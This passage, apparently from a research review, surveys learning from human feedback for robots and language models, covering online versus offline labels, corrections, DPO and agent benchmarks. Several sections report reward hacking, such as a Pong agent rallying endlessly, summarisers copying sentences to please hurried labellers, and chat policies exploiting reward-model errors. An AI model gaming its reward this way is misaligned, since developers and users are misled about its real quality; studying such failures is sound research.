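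| Task | Comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Under an hour each | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | About five hours each | Clear progress on most games; equal to or better than training on the true score on some |
| Backflips | 900 | Under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | Learned |
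| Driving level with other cars | 1,300 | About an hour | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

People saw less than 1% of what the agents did. An Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, or over 900 hours of play at the speed of the clips people compared. The 5,500 comparisons covered 11,000 clips of 25 steps each, about 0.55% of that practice. Labelling 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so the researchers saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

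Clip length affected how long each judgment took, and labellers needed a moment to understand even the shortest clip. The reward model learned more per judgment from longer clips, but less per frame. The team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

To see how much human error mattered, Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective. On Atari, agents trained on 5,500 human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 synthetic ones. The team suggested that human labels were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and labeled at an uneven pace. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level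 of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

People did better than the program in two cases. They preferred clips in which a robot called Ant stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that moves at random rarely overtakes anyone and so rarely scores, but labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single run.

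The agents needed many human judgments largely because they knew nothing at the start. Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For a robot called Swimmer, the goal was to move the middle of its body to the right as fast as possible. The agent couldn't read the description, so it took 700 comparisons to teach it this goal.

### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues normally spread the labelling throughout training. A quarter of the comparisons on the robot tasks, and the first 500 on Atari, showed an untrained policy. The rest showed the agent as it improved, and the researchers requested them less and less often. On Atari, the rate halved after about five million steps and fell to a tenth of its initial level by 45 million.

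In a separate test, the team collected all the labels at the start. Both this version and the original used synthetic labels. The agents trained only on early labels did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, a game in which two players knock a ball back and forth, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

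Labels go stale in this way because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to that in its training clips. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and rarely wins a point. Suppose the reward model learns from such clips that a miss is worth −1 and everything else is worth 0. An agent that rallies forever then gets a total reward of 0, the highest available, and so does an agent that wins every point. Training therefore does not favour winning over rallying.

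As the agent gets better at raising the predicted score, its behavior moves further from the clips that people judged, and gaps in the reward model matter more. New labels help fill those gaps. For example, a person who compares a clip of an endless rally with a clip of a won point will choose the won point, and the reward model learns that winning points matters too. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels wouldn't outweigh new ones.

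This is good evidence that timing matters when an agent learns through a reward model. A program with a fixed goal supplied the labels, so none of the gain can have come from a user discovering what she wanted. But the team averaged results over only three to five runs per task, and the test doesn't show how much human time online labels save.

Online labels take no longer to give than labels given at the start, but someone has to be available throughout the training run, which took about a day on Atari. In 2017, for example, progress on one robot task was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule.

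### Reusing what people taught on earlier tasks

Later researchers found that harder tasks could require far more comparisons. PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns each task from scratch, needed up to 50,000 synthetic labels on some tasks in Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm does things like open doors and close windows. A person taking four seconds per label would need about 56 hours to provide that many.

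Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number of labels twentyfold by first training the reward model on ten earlier tasks. They used meta-learning, which finds starting settings that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. Whenever new labels came in, they returned the reward model to these settings and adapted it again using all the labels for the new task. On six unfamiliar tasks, the resulting agent matched one trained on the true score in all but a button-pressing task. A version that simply continued training from the starting settings did worse.

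PEBBLE had needed 25,000 labels to learn drawer opening, and a twentieth of that is still 1,250. The ten earlier tasks also needed labels, which a program generated from their known reward functions. If people had to supply those labels too, the method would shift much of the work from the new user to earlier ones, and it would be worthwhile only if many later users benefited.

Prior training can also lead an agent to use an approach that doesn't suit a new task. Hejna and Sadigh had real people teach the robot to close a door, and PEBBLE made reasonable progress because slamming the arm into the door was enough. The pre-trained reward model gave higher rewards for grasping the handle first, as in earlier tasks. However, PEBBLE failed completely at closing a window with human labels. The researchers expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the old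 ones.

### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

In the invoice example, seven chosen questions achieved as much as about 200 random ones. In experiments with games and robots, choosing the questions has helped much less, and sometimes not at all.

Like Ngai and Yarowsky, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement between models to choose questions. They selected the pairs of clips on which three models disagreed most, from ten times as many pairs as they needed. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Hejna and Sadigh also used disagreement, and found that it helped on some tasks, especially drawer opening, and made no difference on others.

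*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) gives a more detailed comparison. Its agents learned entirely from old recordings, and a simulated user answered questions by comparing recorded clips. The researchers identified five tasks on which a good reward model clearly mattered. Choosing questions by disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five. On a small maze, disagreement scored 93.5 and random choice scored 78.2, on a scale where 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is that of an agent trained on the true score.

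The advantage did not hold when the researchers trained the policy with a different algorithm. On the same maze, choosing questions by disagreement then scored 54.8, while choosing them at random scored 87.0. These figures are averages of three runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Shin and colleagues then tried labels from six people, who each compared 100 randomly chosen pairs of clips from a larger maze. The researchers trained agents on 15 of each person's labels, picked either at random or by disagreement. Random picks scored slightly higher on average, at 119.75 against 117.25. Agents trained on the true reward scored 134.6. When the researchers pooled all 600 labels and again picked 15, the two methods scored 122.5 and 122.6.

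The team's explanation is that choosing questions well matters more when there are more to choose from, and 100 random pairs may include few very good ones. The experiment also couldn't test whether choosing questions saves people time, because the participants had already answered all 100.

Hejna and Sadigh noticed that the pairs of clips chosen by disagreement often looked identical to their participants, since two clips might differ only slightly in the angles of the robot's joints. A simulated user still identifies the better clip every time, but a person guesses or gives up. The researchers therefore let participants skip questions and mixed in more random ones, which sacrificed some of the theoretical advantage but gave people questions they could answer.

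Random timing can also be good enough when help is useful at almost any moment. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube. Their agent asked for a corrective action only when its progress stalled or reversed. That agent and one that asked at random moments both succeeded every time and used about 13% of their query budgets. An agent that asked at every opportunity used 27%, and one that never asked succeeded 61% of the time. Many moments were about equally good for asking because two numbers described the cube's position and the agent received a constant signal of its distance from the cube.

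More careful methods of choosing questions have done better. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık reviews his group's work on choosing the question whose answer should reveal the most about the user's goals. This needed about a tenth as much data as earlier methods for choosing questions, though that figure is not a direct comparison with random questions. Hejna and Sadigh point out that much of this research assumes simple reward functions built from features researchers defined in advance, which makes good questions easier to find.

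Like the agent that books business trips, a robot can also wait to ask questions until the answers matter. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), an agent estimated how much better its next action would be if it knew the answer to a question. It asked the person to choose between two actions only if the expected improvement was above a threshold.

In a driving simulator with a simulated user, this agent asked fewer questions and scored higher than agents that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain. In a follow-up study, real participants preferred its questions and its driving. The agent had already learned how to act for a range of possible preferences, so it only had to ask questions to find out which ones the user had.

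### Correcting a robot while it works

Physical robots practise much more slowly than simulated ones, so people usually teach them by steering them through a task. A person can supply all the demonstrations in advance, or can let the robot attempt the task and step in to steer it when it goes wrong.

The simplest way to learn from such takeovers is HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to step in and the robot imitates what she does. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, added reinforcement learning. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

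1. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to create examples of success and failure, and a program learns to tell them apart.
2. The person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises on its own and earns a reward when the program detects success. The person takes over briefly when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble.

The robot tries promising actions from a person's corrections and keeps or drops them based on its own successes and failures, so it can become better than its teacher. The researchers advise people against taking over for long stretches and finishing the task themselves, because this makes the robot overestimate how well it is doing and can destabilise training.

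HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task, including installing computer parts, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a flexible timing belt took 6 hours. The robots needed fewer human takeovers as they improved, and eventually none. Robots trained by imitation averaged 49.7%, with the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers on most tasks. The comparison shows that robots learned much more from corrections when they also practiced, but since both methods used corrections, it doesn't show that corrections are better than demonstrations.

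On two of the tasks, the researchers also trained robots on 200 demonstrations without corrections. The table gives success rates over 100 trials.

| What the robot learned from | Inserting a memory card | Fitting a car dashboard panel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 demonstrations, imitated | 12% | 35% |
| Demonstrations and corrections, imitated | 29% | 41% |
| 200 demonstrations, then practice | 48% | 0% |
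| Demonstrations and corrections, with practice | 100% | 100% |

Corrections helped most when the robot was also practising. Without corrections, it never found a way to fit the panel, even with about ten times the usual number of demonstrations. Flipping the object, however, is a single fast movement that is hard to interrupt, and 200 demonstrations followed by practice reached a 100% success rate. Simple imitation reached 47% with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200, while Diffusion Policy, a more flexible imitation method, reached 56% with 200.

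*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to directly testing corrections against demonstrations. A two-armed robot learned entirely by imitation to put a shirt on a hanger, seal a container and pack a takeaway box. People first gave ordinary demonstrations, then corrected the robot over six to ten rounds, with retraining between rounds.

The team set two rules for people who took over control of the robot. They had to move it back to a familiar position before showing it how to finish the current step, and the attempt had to end after that. Moving back may undo some progress, but it teaches the robot to retreat and try again. Retreating is often easier to learn than the step itself, because the robot can start the step from many positions, while only a few final positions count as success. If a robot completes a step half the time and each attempt is independent, three attempts raise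 its chance of success to 87.5%.

Ordinary demonstrations rarely include recoveries from failure. Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.68% of the recordings they sampled from a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. People could stage failures in advance and demonstrate how to recover from them, but the researchers argue that staged failures may not resemble the ones a particular policy produces.

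After five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier project had reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which took about 89 hours. That is about 18 times as long, but the two projects used different robots and learning systems. When the team compared methods on its own robot, corrections were at least twice as efficient as further demonstrations. This comparison gives a better estimate of what correction itself contributes, though it covers only the shirt task, because collecting enough demonstrations for the other real tasks would have taken too many resources. Ordinary HG-DAgger corrections also beat demonstrations, and the recovery rule improved on both.

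Newer studies mostly assume that corrections are useful. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests a new way of learning from them on five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects. Each task starts with 20 demonstrations and continues with corrections. The trial compares the new method with others, including HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, to see how best to use corrections. It does not compare corrections with the same effort spent on demonstrations alone.

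### The time spent watching

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues held human time constant. In the HIL-SERL experiments, a person supervised the robot throughout training, which took an hour and a half for the memory card task. At roughly ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations take 33 minutes, plus the time to reset the task. The corrected robot therefore probably took more of a person's time, despite needing far fewer demonstrations. An extra hour of demonstrations might have narrowed the gap, but this is doubtful because a tenfold increase made no difference to simple imitation on the flipping task.

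Hu and colleagues compared the methods using equal amounts of human-collected data. Attempts that the robot completed alone didn't count towards that amount, even though they were used to train it. If the robot already succeeds with seven shirts out of ten, the operator watches ten attempts to correct three, but the seven successes aren't counted. As the robot improves, the operator has to watch more attempts for each correction, so the measured saving in human effort increasingly overstates the real one.

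This matters little if the operator is already standing by for safety, but an operator who would otherwise have left the robot alone loses the whole session. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan note that people who monitor a robot constantly may miss dangers as they tire, or react late because of a slow network connection.

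A second program can watch the robot in place of a person and call the person when the robot needs help. The difficulty is deciding when it should call. In a simulated drive, Xue and colleagues found that a program based on uncertainty failed to call when the car was pointing in a dangerous direction. Another program, trained on people's past takeovers, called when the car was safe, probably because the people had been overcautious. Xue and colleagues therefore have people judge afterwards whether each call was justified, and train the program on those judgments. The person no longer has to watch constantly, but has to teach the second program as well as the robot.

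## Training language models on human comparisons: labels collected once or throughout

Language models are easier to guide than robots because people can judge a piece of text hours after a model has written it, whereas guiding a robot takes up a person's attention for as long as the robot moves. Developers can therefore collect comparisons either offline, using only text from the starting model, or online, as training proceeds.

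### One early project, two answers

At OpenAI in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting labels once and collecting them throughout training, using GPT-2, an early language model. On two style tasks, the model continued passages from books, and labellers chose the happiest continuation for one task and the most vividly descriptive for the other. On two other tasks, it summarised news articles or posts from Reddit, a discussion site.

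For the style tasks, training on 5,000 offline labels worked about as well as training on 5,000 online labels or 20,000 offline labels. Judges preferred the model trained on 5,000 offline labels to the untrained model 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. They preferred it to the model trained on 5,000 online labels 50% and 48% of the time, and to the model trained on 20,000 offline labels 48% and 47% of the time.

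For summaries, collecting labels throughout training seemed to work better. With 60,000 labels each, the model trained online beat the one trained offline on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's results table, although its introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%. These numbers are noisy. On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 online labels won only 40% of comparisons with a model that had 30,000, and the extra labels are unlikely to have made it worse.

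GPT-2 had probably learned to tell happy text from sad before it received any labels, so a few thousand human choices were enough to train it to write the kind people wanted. Summarising required a bigger change. Before training on human comparisons, the model summarised only 6 of 30 Reddit posts accurately, and afterwards it mostly copied sentences from the text. Labels of its early summaries therefore probably became less useful as the model changed, as happened with the Pong player.

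The online model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, which was a warning sign. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other irrelevant openings. Copying kept the summaries accurate for 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 articles. But labellers also preferred the copies to human-written summaries, 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They liked the first three sentences of the source even more than the model's output.

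The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, so labellers who relied on that check could work fast. The researchers said that collecting labels throughout training was part of the reason they missed this. Training needed labels immediately, and by the time a quality check identified a poor labeller, some of that person's choices had already shaped the reward model. On another occasion, a bug reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which the instructions had told labellers to rate very low. The labellers had no way to stop the run.

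Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batched collection was the right middle ground, partly because slower rounds would leave time for quality checks.

### Weekly rounds

Anthropic soon adopted a similar schedule. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people chat with a model of 52 billion parameters and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They gathered helpfulness comparisons in three stages:

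- 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's replies
- 52,000 comparisons involving replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16
- 22,000 comparisons of replies from trained models, which the team replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks

To test whether the later labels were more useful, the team trained two models with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons collected with the starting model, and the other used equal parts from each of the three stages. People clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

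This is good evidence that new labels should be collected as the policy changes, because real people supplied the labels and judged the results, and both models had the same number of labels. However, Bai and colleagues think their labellers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better for that reason, and only a third of the mixture came from the weekly rounds.

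The researchers' explanation is that the starting model rarely writes an excellent reply, so a reward model trained on its output can't distinguish good replies from excellent ones. In a separate test, they split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed for about 150,000 practice samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting its errors.

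Meta collected labels on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports over a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches, and *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, puts the total at about 1.4 million. For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons of the latest models' answers. The team asked for more complex prompts as the models improved, to target the models' remaining weaknesses.

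Answers become harder to compare as models improve. In the later batches for Llama 2, labellers were much more likely to call one answer only negligibly better or to say they were unsure. Bai and colleagues' final reward model correctly predicted people's choices 74% of the time for the starting model's replies and 67% for the trained models' replies. Labels collected later cover the behaviour that currently matters, but they may take longer to give and be less reliable.

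*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the launch, human judges preferred each new version to the previous one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, but these small gains added up over several rounds. From the third version to the seventh, the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 46.2%.

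When Meta released version 12, the measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. The reward model had preferred version 12 to the previous version 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a sign that the policy is exploiting the reward model. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement, but engagement does not measure whether users judged the behaviour good.

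Repeated rounds also let Meta's developers revise the questions for labellers when they saw new failures or added features such as image generation. Some of the benefit of interaction therefore came from the developers finding out what they wanted. They compared each version with earlier ones, so the project doesn't show how well a single large batch of labels would have worked.

### Four ways to spend the same labels

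The largest reported saving comes from a Google DeepMind team. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained Gemma, a model with nine billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts with one comparison each. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real people's choices, made the comparisons. The team tested four methods:

1. Offline: the starting policy writes every pair of responses. The reward model learns from all the choices, and then the policy trains against the reward model.
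2. Periodic: after every 25,600 choices, the team trains a new reward model and a new policy on all the choices so far. The new policy writes the next pairs.
3. Online: both models update after every 64 choices. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulated user compares two of them, picked at random.
4. Information-directed: this works like the online method, but the system picks the two responses whose comparison should teach the reward model most.

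The online methods also train the policy further between labels, on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores, including responses to another 64 prompts that the simulated user hasn't judged.

Online training of this kind often works for a while and then collapses. The team prevented this with an "affirmative nudge", a small constant added to each response's training signal. Normally, the signal is the predicted chance that the response beats its rival, minus one half. If that chance is 70%, the signal is +0.2 for the likely winner and −0.2 for the likely loser. With a nudge of 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages good responses slightly more than it discourages bad ones.

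The information-directed method adds 100 small networks to the reward model. Each makes its own prediction of which response the user will choose. The system checks all 120 possible pairs among the 16 responses and asks about the pair on which the predictions vary most.

Suppose half of the networks give response A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. Their average is 50%, and the user's choice will show which half was closer to the truth. If all 100 networks give it 50%, the average is also 50%, but the responses are probably about equally good and the reward model will learn little from the choice. A method that uses only the average can't distinguish these cases.

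In one example, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The most informative pair of answers was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate the offline method reached with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, the gains reported for earlier methods of choosing comparisons were two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts.

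### What the tenfold saving includes

Asghari and colleagues show each component's contribution in graphs, without exact numbers. All three alternatives did much better than the offline method, and information-directed questions did best. Updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, was only somewhat better than offline training. Without the nudge, performance collapsed. Slower learning delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy prevented it, but both gave a lower win rate than the nudge. The tenfold saving therefore comes from combining online labels, information-directed questions and a more stable training method.

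The result is also weak evidence about collecting labels in ordinary batches. The periodic method first retrains after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it is still identical to the offline method. Ten rounds of 2,000 labels might achieve much of the gain, and would be far easier to run with real people than the roughly 300 updates the online methods make on 20,000 labels.

The paper also projects that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones. The team made this projection by fitting a simple curve to each method's win rates and extending both curves. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as any method received in the experiment, and a small error in the offline curve would change the projection greatly.

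The same Gemini-based model supplied every choice and scored the final policies for all four methods, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. But a method that learns the model's preferences faster also learns its quirks faster, and both raise the method's score. The simulated user also makes mistakes in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Real labellers take shortcuts, as Ziegler and colleagues found, and may struggle with the pairs that a program selects as most informative.

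Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from choosing which pairs to label when they trained models with up to seven billion parameters on AI judgments of the models' current output. The chosen pairs gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random pairs, even with GPT-5 as the judge, and choosing them made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

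The two studies used almost opposite methods to choose pairs. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs on which their networks disagreed. Oh and colleagues first selected the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. A large predicted difference often means that the model can already predict the label with high confidence. Oh and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against one method of choosing pairs, and they acknowledge that they tested only one.

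Choosing the pairs did help in one fragile case. A small Gemma model sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs, losing an average of 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points on general tests, depending on the judge, but it lost almost nothing with chosen pairs. Some models in the study that were trained with a weak judge won over 90% of comparisons while their general test scores fell by more than ten points.

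Researchers are still developing better ways to choose which pairs of responses to compare. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the policy a bonus for trying kinds of responses that past comparisons reveal little about, and reports better results than strong alternatives with the same amount of data. The bonus has to be well designed, since Li and Yan proved that some methods of this type can keep collecting useless comparisons for an exponentially long time.

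### The case for a small, fixed dataset

A well-chosen set of examples may make long rounds of comparisons unnecessary. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 carefully selected requests with good answers, and used no comparisons. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. The researchers argued that a language model learns nearly all of its knowledge from general text, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use.

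Later work supported the idea that the quality of training examples can matter more than their number. The AlpaGasus project (Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to select about 9,000 of 52,000 machine-written examples. A model trained on the selected examples did better than one trained on all 52,000.

These results are consistent with those from Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, where 5,000 labels worked as well as 20,000. A model needs little guidance to do something it can already do. Random pairs also did well in experiments by Oh and colleagues, who offer a similar explanation.

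But 1,000 written answers can take as much human effort as a much larger number of comparisons. If each answer takes ten minutes to find or write and check, the set takes 167 hours, which is enough time to make 10,000 comparisons at one minute each. *LIMA* also compared its model with other companies' products, not with the same model after further rounds of feedback. It therefore shows how well a model can do with guidance given once, but not how much more interaction would have improved it.

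Other researchers keep the comparisons but simplify the training. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the policy itself as a source of scores: a response scores highly if training has made it more likely than it was under the starting policy. In symbols, the score is

β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the current probability of response y, π₀(y) is its starting probability, and β sets the scale. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The predicted chance of the user's choice is then 80%, and further training raises it.

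DPO usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training, so the method is simple and needs little compute. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges evidence that online methods often produce better results, but argues that offline methods are still worth improving.

Offline training is particularly attractive for agents because each practice attempt may involve many steps, so skipping practice saves computing. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent for long research tasks without any practice during DPO. The agent first makes several attempts at each task, and a language model scores them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives four comparisons per task, or about 21,000 in total. People don't make any of these comparisons, so the results don't show how much human guidance such an agent needs.

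### Fresh labels or fresh samples

Research on language models uses "offline" for two things. In the experiments by Ziegler, Bai and Asghari and their colleagues, the labels were old, but the models still trained on text they had just written, which a reward model scored. In offline DPO, the text is old too. When online DPO beats offline DPO, the gain may therefore come entirely from the new text.

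*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a large preference model in place of the human labeller. The offline method trained the policy directly on labelled pairs. The online method used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged the policy's new responses. Online training performed better on all four datasets, although it used no extra labels from the large model.

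The researchers then saved all the responses generated during the online run, shuffled them, and used them to train the offline method. On three of the four datasets, this barely helped. Training offline on responses from the final, best online policy also helped only a little. But when they shuffled the data only slightly, performance held up. The policy apparently needs examples of roughly its current behaviour at each stage of training, and good examples from other stages work much less well.

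In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often the latest version of the policy wrote new responses. A reward model that stayed fixed throughout training scored the responses to everyday requests, and a program checked the answers to maths problems. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday requests judged by GPT-4o, and the share of correct answers on Math500, a set of maths problems.

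| Source of the training responses | Everyday requests | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| Starting policy only | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| Latest policy, updated every 10 steps | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| Latest policy, updated every step | 62.8% | 58.7% |

Fresh samples helped a lot on everyday requests, even without new human labels. They also helped in maths, where the checking program stays accurate as the policy changes. Updating every ten steps worked about as well as updating every step.

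In these experiments, people gave all their guidance before training, so from the user's point of view even the "online" versions learned from guidance given once. Neither study tested what fresh human labels would have added. Bai and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized datasets comes closest to isolating that effect, because both models practised on fresh text and only the labels differed. However, the comparison matched the number of labels without measuring how long people took to give them.

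*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that training on fresh samples is still limited by what the model itself produces. If the model never writes a good answer to some kind of request, people can't show it one by choosing between its answers. They can do so by writing the missing material themselves, as the labellers for Llama 3 sometimes did when they edited the better response.

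A frozen reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy trains. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the smaller preference model agreed with the simulated human less often as training went on, and performance rose at first and then fell for both online and offline methods. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem, in which their reward model favoured long answers. The policy's answers to everyday requests kept getting longer, and the team had to correct for length when choosing which version to keep.

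## Benchmarks: complete briefs, incomplete briefs and clarifying questions

Most people who use an agent never train it. They guide it only through their description of the task and whatever they add while it works. Researchers study this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results.

Benchmark scores are easy to misread because benchmarks differ in how much they tell the agent. A complete brief contains everything the agent needs to know about the task, while an incomplete brief leaves out details the user cares about, so the agent has to guess them. If the agent can ask clarifying questions, it may recover some of what is missing. An agent that fails with a complete brief probably couldn't do the work, and telling it more about the user's wishes may not help, whereas one that fails with an incomplete brief may only have guessed wrong.

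### Complete briefs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents do real paid work from a complete brief. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The professional who had done each job supplied the brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

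An agent gets the brief and the files, works alone and hands in its result. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the index, later published higher rates in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's page about the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

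| Agent | Automation rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year without clients having to explain more, so a lack of guidance was not the main thing holding back the 2025 agents. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of those agents' results, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos ran for 8 seconds when the brief asked for 8 minutes, and a longer brief would hardly have fixed that.

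Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety gave the agents it tested up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that reviews each draft as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The working agent gets repeated feedback without taking any of the user's time, but the reviewer can't check for preferences that the brief leaves out.

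The briefs were also better than most users would write. Mazeika and colleagues went back to the freelancers for clarifications and missing materials when needed, and left out jobs that require interaction with the client. The index therefore measures how often an agent succeeds after someone else has asked the clarifying questions.

Even a detailed specification can leave the user with work to do. In another experiment, coding agents built 90 versions of an application from one specification for a shared board where a team reviews its recent work. The strongest models scored close to the maximum of 42 points for the application's functions, but in 44% of runs the application failed at the first attempt to deploy it in a container, a package that lets software run on different machines.

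Giving the model more time to reason removed much of the need for corrections. At the higher of two effort settings, the share of runs that were perfect at the first attempt rose from 28% to 89%, and users needed about a fifth as many corrective prompts. This added 9 to 29% to the cost. A browser tool for testing the application added 42 to 68% to the cost and didn't improve the functional score.

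A little more guidance did improve appearance. A prompt about design raised the visual rating from 3.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and a one-paragraph paraphrase of it worked just as well. These results all come from one application, so the percentages may be quite different for other software.

### The same information, one piece at a time

A user can also have all the necessary information but give it gradually. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and maths problems, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the full instructions at once. They did almost as well with all the pieces in a single message as with the original wording, so the loss came from spreading the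 information over the conversation.

The models often filled the gaps with assumptions and produced a full answer before they had all the information. They then kept that answer when later messages showed it was wrong. Their best attempts got only slightly worse, but the results varied much more from one attempt to the next. A user who has explained a task in pieces may therefore do better to start a new conversation with everything in one message.

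In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on maths, logic, biology and medical problems with missing facts. On one set of maths problems, the models still often stopped asking too soon and guessed when they could ask for only one fact at a time.

On logic and biology problems, however, models often gathered more of the facts they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns instead of asking them all at once. Each answer could guide the next question, as in the search for the invoice cut-off.

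Laban and colleagues' simulated user supplied the missing pieces over the course of the conversation, while the models that Huang and colleagues tested had to work out what was missing and ask for it. Because of this difference, the newer results don't show whether the 39% loss has shrunk, only that models still answer prematurely.

### What questions add to a vague request

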